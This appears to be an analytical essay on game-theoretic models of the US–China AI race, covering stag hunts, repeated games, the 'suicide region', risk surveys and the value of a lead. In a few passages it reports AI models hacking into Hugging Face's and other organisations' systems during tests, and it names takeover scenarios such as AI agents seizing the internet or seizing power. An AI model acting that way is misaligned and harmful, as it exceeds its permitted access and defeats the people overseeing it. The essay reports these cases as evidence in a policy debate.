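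For AI, the result complicates the case for transparency. Evidence that American and Chinese models are only a few months apart might calm both governments if they think a few months don't matter, but it gives them a reason to skip tests if they think a few months would be decisive.

In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. In an extension where half the danger comes from the loser's own tests, both states take less care, because part of each state's safety effort now helps only if its rival wins. With a maximum capability of 1 and neither state knowing anything about capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 44 to 69 percent.

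### When the country behind gambles

In these models, a close race is the most dangerous, at least when both sides know it is close. That can change if countries can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two countries that decide in each period whether to deploy a new technology now or wait until they understand it better. Deploying a more capable version makes a country more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

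A simplified example shows why a laggard might not wait. Suppose that waiting guarantees defeat, and that defeat is half as bad as disaster. Deploying its immature technology at once gives the laggard a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 percent chance of defeat anyway. If disaster counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.45 from deploying and 0.5 from waiting, so the laggard deploys. If defeat were only a fifth as bad as disaster, the expected loss would be 0.24 from deploying and 0.2 from waiting, so it would wait.

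Closing the gap can make the race safer, because a laggard that caught up could deploy something equally capable that it understood better, or wait with a fair chance of winning later. Widening the gap can also make the race safer, because a country too far behind for a gamble to work has no reason to try one. A laggard is dangerous when it is close enough to have a chance and hostile enough to take it. The leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Roussel and colleagues' "subversion" world, in which a leader pauses while a laggard races, has a similar logic.

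If China is seven or eight months behind, this argument could support either helping it catch up or holding it back further. Stafford and his co-authors are wary of both and suggest that reducing enmity may work better, because in their model more enmity never makes the race safer.

They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, the countries deploy their most powerful technology at every stage of the race if it carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Just above 17 percent, the laggard can hold back. Research that lowered the risk from just above that threshold to just below it would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though further improvements would lower it again. A partial fix could persuade a country to deploy a system that it would otherwise have left alone, even if cooperation on safety may usually be the easy part of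 a US–China agreement.

### How repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma

A country that can watch its rival can also punish it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, there is some chance of another round after each one. A country can race in every round, or hold back until its rival races and then race in every round after that. The table gives the total expected payoffs for these two strategies.

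| Chance of another round | Both hold back | Races against a rival that starts by holding back | Both race | Starts by holding back against a racer | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 80% |
| 90% | 30 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 20% |

In both rows mutual restraint is the best outcome, but racing is still the better reply to a racer, as in a stag hunt. A country that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so the more likely further rounds are, the less confident a country needs to be that the other will hold back before it does the same. If the chance of another round is below 50 percent, the expected later losses are smaller than the gain, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. It also remains one if both sides know which round is the last. Both will race in that round whatever has happened, so racing in the round before loses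 them nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The arrival of AGI could be such a last round. Abraham and colleagues therefore built a repeated version of their RAND model in which the game stops when AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the two countries then collect interim returns from ordinary AI and choose again. When AGI does arrive, they get the payoffs of the one-shot model, in which a country that races alone adds g to its expected prize, and racing by either country lowers each country's payoff by c.

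Let iR be a country's interim return when both hold back, iP its return when both race, and iT its return from racing alone. If each country has to pick one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

(1 − p)(g − c) < p(iR − iT).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, g was 16 and c was 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the condition holds only if a country earns about 0.67 more per round from ordinary AI by holding back than by racing alone. This is hard to meet. Slower development might avoid accidents and a public backlash, but the faster developer could easily sell more. Profits earned before AGI arrives can even make racing the better reply to restraint in a stag hunt. With c at 25, holding back remains the better reply only if racing alone earns less than 1 extra per round.

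The threat of retaliation helps more. Suppose that both countries hold back until one races, after which both race until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then stable when

c + [p/(1 − p)](iR − iP) > (1 − p)g + p(iT − iP).

A country has reason to keep cooperating if it would lose more by starting a race than it would gain in the single round before its rival responds. The loss is the harm from a catastrophe plus the difference between the interim returns from restraint and from racing. Abraham and colleagues stress the interim returns. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and ordinary AI yields higher returns under mutual restraint than in a mutual race, the loss is very large and cooperation can last.

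Retaliation matters even without those returns. With all of them set to zero, the condition becomes c > (1 − p)g, whereas the one-shot model requires c > g. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start only if AGI happens to arrive before its rival reacts, but it has to bear the catastrophe cost whenever AGI arrives. The confidence threshold falls in the same proportion:

q* = (1 − p)g / c

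If g is 16, c is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country needs to be only 16 percent sure that its rival will cooperate. The required confidence rises to 40 percent if the chance of arrival is 25 percent, and to 80 percent if it is 50 percent. If the chance is above 62.5 percent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

A "round" here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and match it. If AGI has a 3 percent chance of arriving each month and a country can react within a month, the threshold is about 5 percent. If reacting takes a year, AGI has a 31 percent chance of arriving first, and the threshold is 49 percent. Faster detection can therefore replace much of the trust the countries would otherwise need.

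The weak point is the assumption that p stays constant. Abraham and colleagues note that the chance of reaching AGI could rise as knowledge accumulates. If both governments expect it to pass 62.5 percent at some known date, they will race then whatever has happened before. The threat of retaliation therefore can't prevent racing in the previous round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the present. Restraint could still hold if the date is uncertain or interim returns are large enough. It also survives if c is greater than g, because then the game was a stag hunt from the start.

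Detection is also central to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race ends at or before a definite point in every equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of each other's actions slowly enough, racing for ever is also an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain.

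Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when the firms have little trust in each other. With moderate trust, they may stop at once, but they may also race to disaster. Getting better at detecting whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse at moderate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. A government negotiating a pause would also be tempted to let the other side stop first.

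*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a pause between the United States and China. If the two countries are equally capable, the pause holds only if a country that secretly resumed development would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response make cooperation possible in more cases.

### The suicide region

All of these arguments rely on the fear of catastrophe to restrain a country that might otherwise race. The economist David Tan argues that this fear has no effect once a race is under way. He makes this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a May revision of the December 2025 paper that introduced the "suicide region". In his model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a fixed cost and, if the AGI is safe, takes most or all of its value. If the AGI is unsafe, both countries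 suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose that AGI is worth 30, deploying it costs 10, it has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The table shows how a country fares if it deploys first and if its rival does.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Deploys first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |

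A catastrophe ten times as bad makes both outcomes much worse but leaves the difference between them at 14, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both. With these numbers, a country wants to deploy before its rival whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 37.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, or more than 262.5 when the loss is 1,000. The suicide region is the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold, where each country rushes to deploy something it expects to make it worse off. A larger catastrophe widens the region. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

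This is consistent with RAND's one-shot table, where c, the loss from a catastrophe, also cancels when the rival is already racing. In that table, c counts against racing only when the rival holds back, which is why a large enough c makes mutual restraint stable. Tan similarly notes that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race begins, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as the default, so they disagree about whether mutual restraint is still available.

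Adding that option to Tan's example changes the conclusion. Suppose each country gets 0 if neither deploys, and each has an even chance of being first if both try at once. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, R is 0, T is −6, P is −13 and S is −20, which makes the game a stag hunt with a confidence threshold of 54 percent. If the loss is 1,000, the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold falls to about 4 percent. The suicide region is exactly the range of values in which the game is a stag hunt. A larger catastrophe widens that range and lowers the confidence each country needs in the other to hold back.

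Tan's pessimism therefore depends on the claim that neither country can expect the other to wait. Tan allows that if reliable monitoring shows a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, a country can safely wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. But a laggard could also learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and might then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model has the same frustrated laggard, and in Tan's game defeat is close to total.

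Tan would combine monitoring with a promise to share AGI's value. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, if the second country were guaranteed 40 percent of that value, neither would want to deploy first until AGI was worth 62.5, which is also when deployment becomes worthwhile for the two countries together. For a catastrophe cost of 1,000, the share would have to be about 49 percent. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the catastrophe cost to one country, which Tan admits nobody could pay, although a smaller deposit would still help. Two states would also have to settle who would hold the money.

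### When the danger depends on who races and how fast

The loss from a catastrophe cancels only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever country deploys and however the other behaves, so it doesn't cancel when one country thinks its own AI is safer. If a country puts its chance of deploying safely at 85 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, a catastrophe loss of 100 adds 10 to the advantage of going first, and a loss of 1,000 adds 100. Greater fear of catastrophe then gives the country more reason to race. Tan points to AI executives who justify competing by saying that less careful rivals would otherwise lead. The same formula implies that a country that thought its rival's AI was safer would be more willing to let the rival win, but few governments seem likely to think that.

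The number of racers also matters. In Tan's model the first deployment ends the game, so a second project adds no danger. Suppose instead that a country is deciding whether to deploy at the same moment as a rival that is certain to deploy. In the example above, an even chance of being first is worth 7 more than letting the rival go ahead. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, that gain disappears once the second project raises the total risk from 20 to about 20.7 percent. If the loss is 100, the risk would have to rise to about 26 percent. A very large loss therefore makes the cancellation fragile, because even a slight increase in risk outweighs the gain from deploying.

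Speed has a similar effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. In its main scenario, going slower usually lowers the risk of catastrophe because safety research has more time. A laboratory that goes faster therefore adds to the danger it faces itself. With three laboratories, each takes account of about a third of the danger it adds, so the harm from a catastrophe still affects its choice, but less than it should.

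In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of that gap if it is removed first, and 65 percent on average over the two possible orders of removal. Most of the haste therefore comes from wanting to win, as Tan would expect, though shared danger still slows the laboratories. The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the incentive to win so that the laboratories would race that fast.

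*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the clearest counterexample to Tan's conclusion. In the model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is danger only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, and the risk then depends on the size of that gap. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high enough, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

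In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger slows the race because the leader can reduce the danger by itself. Only the most advanced system creates risk, so when the leader pauses, the risk falls as safety research catches up, even if the laggard continues at full speed. The leader gives up some of its advantage by pausing but doesn't lose the contest, because each firm's profits depend on its capabilities at every moment and no firm ever wins outright. In Tan's model, the first deployment decides the contest. A government that expects AI to bring steadily growing advantages therefore has reason to prefer Fudenberg and Koh's model, while one that expects a decisive breakthrough has reason to prefer Tan's. The models differ less when progress is hidden, since Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can build up a lead before their rivals see it.

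### From firms to states

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that competitors can race towards something they expect to harm them. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for a firm, but firms race anyway. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes disaster more likely if AGI arrives. The paper considers remedies including mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves in advance.

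Washington could use some of these remedies at home by merging or regulating American laboratories, and Beijing could do the same with Chinese ones, leaving two competitors instead of many. But no authority could merge the two countries or impose Gan's common speed rule on both. The countries would have to enforce the rule on each other, for example through retaliation, as in RAND's repeated model.

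States also have different things to lose than firms do. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted wider social losses. A government that cares about its citizens' lives would count many of those losses. It might also fear defeat far more than a company fears losing customers, which in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's terms means higher enmity and a stronger temptation to take risks when behind. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a firm eventually has to release its best models to earn money from them, whereas a government can keep a military system secret for years.

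## Estimates of the prize, the catastrophe and the cost of losing

Applying any of these models to the real contest requires estimates of how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, how much a country gains by being first, and how much it loses if its rival is first. Researchers have run surveys about the catastrophe. Estimates of the gain and the loss rest mostly on argument, although test scores give some idea of how quickly the country behind catches up.

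### How likely a catastrophe is

Many of the figures people cite come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers on which Roussel and colleagues partly based their 15 percent risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the survey's questions, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures.

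If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the formula in the LessWrong post gives a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. At that ratio, the median answer gives a prisoner's dilemma and the mean gives a stag hunt.

The answers also depend on the audience and the wording. When researchers asked attendees at a public event at Harvard University a similar question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The attendees had chosen to come, the question added a remark about "unimpeded" AI, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

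Several people who have worked at leading laboratories give figures well above the researchers' median. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI do what its makers intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was responding to a colleague who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race, cites Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

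The last column of the table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of how good winning is, for the LessWrong formula to give a stag hunt.

| Estimate from | What it covers | Chance | Catastrophe must be worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median, 2023 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | 19 |
| Hubinger | extinction within ten years | over 10% | 9 at most |
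| Researchers' mean, 2023 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 16.2% | 5.2 |
| Amodei | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, no date | 10–25% | 3 to 9 |
| Bengio, 2023 | a catastrophic outcome, no date | 20% | 4 |
| Irving | extinction, no date | about 50% | 1 |
| Williams (as reported) | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | 0.4 |

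The formula uses the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and none of these estimates measures quite that. Someone who sees a 10 percent risk over the next ten years, and a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by then, puts the risk from building it at about 20 percent. Estimates with a deadline can therefore understate the risk from building it, making the game look more like a prisoner's dilemma than the person giving them believes it is.

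Estimates of catastrophe differ in severity as much as in probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if development went on as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A very severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, and a government that expected superintelligence to determine the course of the century would be very unlikely to give it up to avoid losses of that size.

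The 2023 median supports low estimates, since at least half of the researchers who answered put the risk at 5 percent or less. The worst incidents so far have also done little harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into other organisations during tests. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

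Amodei, whose own range goes up to 25 percent, rejects the idea that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it.

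The July incidents also support higher estimates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Against racing to AGI* lists five ways things could go wrong: AI seizes power, a person or group uses AI to seize power, a preventive war breaks out, a series of disruptions ends in collapse, or humans gradually hand over control to machines. If each had an independent 4 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent.

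But the second of those five is a disaster mainly for the losers. A government that expects to win the race, and to control what it wins, may see it as the prize. The sum of all five is a fair measure of the danger to humanity, but it overstates the danger to that government.

Surveys of experts have known biases, but it is hard to tell which way these skew the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers may be less worried about the risks, or more worried because they expect powerful AI soon. Expert opinion also changes quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, researchers' median estimate of the year by which human-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047.

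In RAND's model, only the harm that racing adds counts against it, so a high estimate of the danger doesn't by itself favour restraint. In the example used earlier, speed was worth 16. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the game is a stag hunt once a catastrophe would cost more than 80. If it adds only 5 points, a catastrophe would have to cost more than 320. Someone who thinks AI is about equally dangerous at any speed therefore has little reason to slow down, but may have a very good reason to stop.

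There is less evidence about this difference than about the overall risk. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought practical precautions would cut the number of risks above 10 percent from 18 to 5, but taking precautions is not the same as slowing down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety. He adds that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers could have learned little from the weaker models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones. On that view, holding back becomes more valuable as AI improves, and a game that was a prisoner's dilemma in 2023 could since have become a stag hunt.

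### Whose estimate counts

The game depends on the danger that governments perceive, and none of the people in the table runs a government. Roussel and colleagues treat a catastrophe as equally bad for both countries, but they suggest that letting the two countries' beliefs differ would change the results.

In *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the blogger act65 (2025) argues that AGI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually becomes a stag hunt because an empty sea benefits nobody and everyone can see the fish running out. AI, by contrast, doesn't run out with use, and a rival's safety failures are mostly invisible. Claims that AGI would end strategic competition can keep the race going even if they are false, as long as decision-makers believe them.

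By that argument, the contest remains a prisoner's dilemma only while both sides think they can race and stay in control, so public evidence of AI escaping control could turn it into a stag hunt. The July incidents were a small test of this. Because the companies disclosed them, each government could assume that the other had heard, but officials could still disagree about whether the incidents showed a deep problem or careless testing. Two months later, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both countries as racing on while voicing concerns of their own. Governments might do this because they think the risk is small, or because they think it is large but expect the other to race.

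Officials also have to judge the people who give them estimates. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company could benefit from rules that kept its competitors from catching up. Other companies have the opposite incentive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation. A politician who discounts advice like Amodei's and accepts advice like Andreessen's will estimate a small catastrophe cost and a large cost of losing, and will probably see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma.

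### What the first country would win

Those who think the prize is enormous usually mean a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". They reason that AGI could do most work, including scientific research, and that the country controlling it would turn a huge economic and technological lead into a military one. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei compared the arrival of AGI to the sudden appearance of a country of ten million people, all Nobel Prize winners in every field. If AI also speeds up the development of better AI, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close.

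Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more limited claim. It argues that a government could put a new AI capability into military use within weeks, and that more computing power leads to better algorithms, which make the remaining computing power more productive. But it says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. This description fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no outright winner, better than it fits Tan's.

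Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough. Suppose AI passes through numbered levels of capability. Believers in a decisive advantage seem to imagine some level that defeats everyone below it. It is at least as plausible, they argue, that level 30 defeats level 15 but not level 29. The winner would then need a very large lead, and a rival has several ways to prevent one:

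- It can copy. A follower can train its own model on the answers of a leading one, a technique called distillation, so catching up takes less effort than moving ahead.
- It can steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies were generally at level 2 or 3 in 2025, and only level 5 would keep out a determined and well-resourced state.
- It can sabotage or attack the leader's computers.

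Even a large lead in software might take years to become a military one, since an army also needs drones and other weapons in large numbers, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Very rapid self-improvement by AI could produce a large enough lead but, as Katzke and Futerman also argue, would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. A country that lost control would lose the advantage too.

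They admit that none of this is conclusive. AI could help companies protect their models, and improvements in algorithms could compound fast enough to leave rivals behind.

Their payoff tables show how much these doubts would change. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume, lower P because a race is dangerous, and then lower T because a lone racer may not gain a decisive advantage. The thresholds below follow from their numbers.

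| View of the race | T | R | P | S | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | none (prisoner's dilemma) |
| A race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | none (prisoner's dilemma) |
| A decisive advantage is also less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last row that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. They also argue that cooperation would bring further benefits, such as joint safety research, and that enforcement could lower the payoff from racing. Their argument depends on such changes. For instance, if cooperation raised R from 3 to 4, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

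The case may also be stronger than the tables show. If the winner can't dominate the loser, S should rise when T falls, but the tables keep S at 0. Raising S by as much as T falls, from 0 to 1, makes the two choices equally good whatever the rival does. The prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken and harmony meet at exactly this point, so a small change in the payoffs could produce any of them.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller prize makes a mutual pause between equals stable at a lower cost of catastrophe. The threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if a country that loses safely still gets 30 percent of the value of a safe win.

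### How quickly the country behind catches up

Estimates of the gap between the two countries differ on which has been ahead and by how much. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), reports that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", but on Epoch AI's index the United States never lost the lead. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the US government's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggests.

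Published comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. One of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face incident was more capable than anything the company had on sale. The gap between the two countries' best secret systems could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between their public ones, and each government has to guess which.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models show how fast abilities spread beyond the company that first developed them. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A country that comes second would then have something close to the winner's technology within half a year, which would make first place less valuable unless those months are decisive. This could change, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun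 to keep their best models to themselves.

The United States has a much larger lead over China in computing power than in AI models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Yet American models are so far only a few months ahead, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese talent, gaps in American chip export rules, and distillation. It argues that the lead in models could grow to between 12 and 24 months if Washington closed those gaps and stopped distillation.

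All of these figures describe a world where both countries are racing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the payoff for holding back alone depends on what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces itself and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means.

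For example, suppose the United States is eight months ahead and works at half speed for a year, making six months of normal progress. The table shows its lead at the end of the year under different assumptions about China.

| What happens in China | China's progress | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All its progress is its own and continues at full speed | 12 months | 2 months |
| Half depends on American models and slows with them | 9 months | 5 months |
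| Half depends on American models and the United States cuts off access | 6 months | 8 months |

If China relies heavily on copying, S is higher for the United States than most arguments for racing assume, and copying alone can't put China ahead. People who say Chinese laboratories stay close only by taking American technology therefore have less reason to fear a modest American slowdown.

Cutting off access makes American restraint safer, so Washington would need less trust to hold back. But it also makes an American lead last longer, which raises T for the United States and lowers S for China. Beijing would therefore have more to lose from trusting Washington.

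Ordinary safety rules, such as testing requirements, would probably have very little effect on who comes first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would set American developers back 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power. A 2 percent loss would reduce that advantage to 9.8 times. The estimate doesn't apply to a unilateral pause, which would set American developers back far more.

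### How bad it would be to lose

At one extreme, losing means permanent subjection. Aschenbrenner wrote, in a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Anthropic argues that dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that those people can refuse. Powerful AI could do the work instead, and a government that led in AI could sell the same tools to others. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, even as he proposes a slower pace.

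Much of this concerns how the winner would treat its own citizens and those of its allies. That is a moral reason to care who wins, but it affects the national payoffs only if the winner can also coerce its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between these two issues and argue that losing would be much less bad if the winner lacked a decisive advantage, because the other countries could resist together and might catch up.

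The cost of losing also depends on the likely winner's goals. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care, research and government services, rather than aim for AGI. China's armed forces and security agencies are also looking for better weapons. If Chan is right, a Chinese lead might mean lost markets and a more dangerous Chinese military, which would be serious but far short of world domination. China's goals could change if AGI began to look close.

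Evidence about Chinese fears of an American victory is thinner. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to one of its models, which is especially good at finding software flaws: China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. American proposals also give Chinese officials grounds for concern. Anthropic wants a lead of up to two years, partly so that democracies can negotiate with authoritarian states on favourable terms, and Beijing may see that as a description of what losing would be like.

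In the LessWrong model, the worse a government considers losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Suppose the winner has a 16.2 percent chance of losing control, which is the researchers' mean estimate, and that victory is worth 10 and catastrophe −90. If losing is worth 0, a government should hold back when it is at least 40 percent sure that its rival will too. The threshold rises to 57 percent if losing is worth −10, and to 87 percent if losing is as bad as the catastrophe.

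Other descriptions of the contest have no loser in this sense. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, start from the economics of shared goods. In a race, they write, two players compete for something that only one of them can have. But one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it, and anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. Their stag includes the profits from trade in AI and joint work on problems such as deception by AI and lost jobs, along with the avoided mistakes mentioned earlier. Countries would pursue it by building international institutions and ways to settle disputes, and none would have to stop developing superintelligence.

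The shared-goods argument is a reasonable account of much ordinary business. But supporters of racing care mainly about the lead, and two countries can't both be ahead, even if they use the same model. Chip sales affect both ordinary business and the lead. Babic and Wong defend American sales to China on the grounds that they make electronics cheaper for American households and give the United States influence over countries that depend on its technology. Anthropic counts the same sales as a loss because they would help China catch up. Whether selling chips is cooperation or a blunder depends on how much a lead is worth, which the shared-goods argument doesn't settle.

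### More players and more choices

Many critics doubt that a game with two countries and two choices each can represent this contest. The payoffs may be unequal, but modellers can handle that easily, and Roussel and colleagues already give the leader and the laggard different payoffs. It is harder to model countries with different goals. If China wants useful AI in its factories and the US wants to reach AGI first, "racing" means something different for each. A Chinese drive to put AI into hospitals would then look like part of a race to AGI that China hasn't entered.

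Companies' goals can also differ from their governments'. Chan describes a Chinese government with other priorities, but Roussel and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Gul considers each of China's many laboratories strong enough to affect the economics of AI. In the United States, Karpf sees companies racing for customers and investors' money, and that race would continue even if China stopped. Even with a promise from Beijing, an American government that wanted to hold back would first have to restrain its own companies.

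Roussel and colleagues accept that states are not single decision-makers. For example, they say the American electoral cycle may lead a president to prefer a short-term success to the country's long-term interest. They defend a two-player model on the grounds that the necessary computers and talent are concentrated in very few places, which is a good reason to leave out most other countries for now. Similarly, Anthropic regards China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories at the frontier.

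Other countries still affect the payoffs. The most advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments could help enforce an agreement or undermine it. Babic and Wong expect medium-sized powers such as Saudi Arabia, France and India to find roles of their own. If one of them could eventually build superintelligence, a pause would become less valuable to both the US and China the longer it lasted. Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also acknowledge that the loser of the race might later build its own superintelligence, a possibility their model excludes.

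Limiting each country to either racing or holding back is the simplification that matters most for policy. Roussel and colleagues defend this as closer to how governments decide than a continuous scale of safety, though they suggest adding a middle option, in which a country keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety. Amodei's "pacing" is one such option, because models would keep improving while companies took time to test and secure them.

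A middle option can be a different game from a full stop. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, racing gains a country an extra 16 and adds 10 in shared harm. Suppose the two countries consider giving up only a tenth of that speed advantage, worth 1.6, and this first bit of caution removes half of the shared harm, worth 5. Racing against a cautious rival would then gain 1.6 and add 5 in harm. This smaller bargain is a stag hunt with a threshold of 32 percent, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the first precautions being the most useful ones, because if a little caution achieved almost nothing, the smaller bargain would be no easier than the larger.

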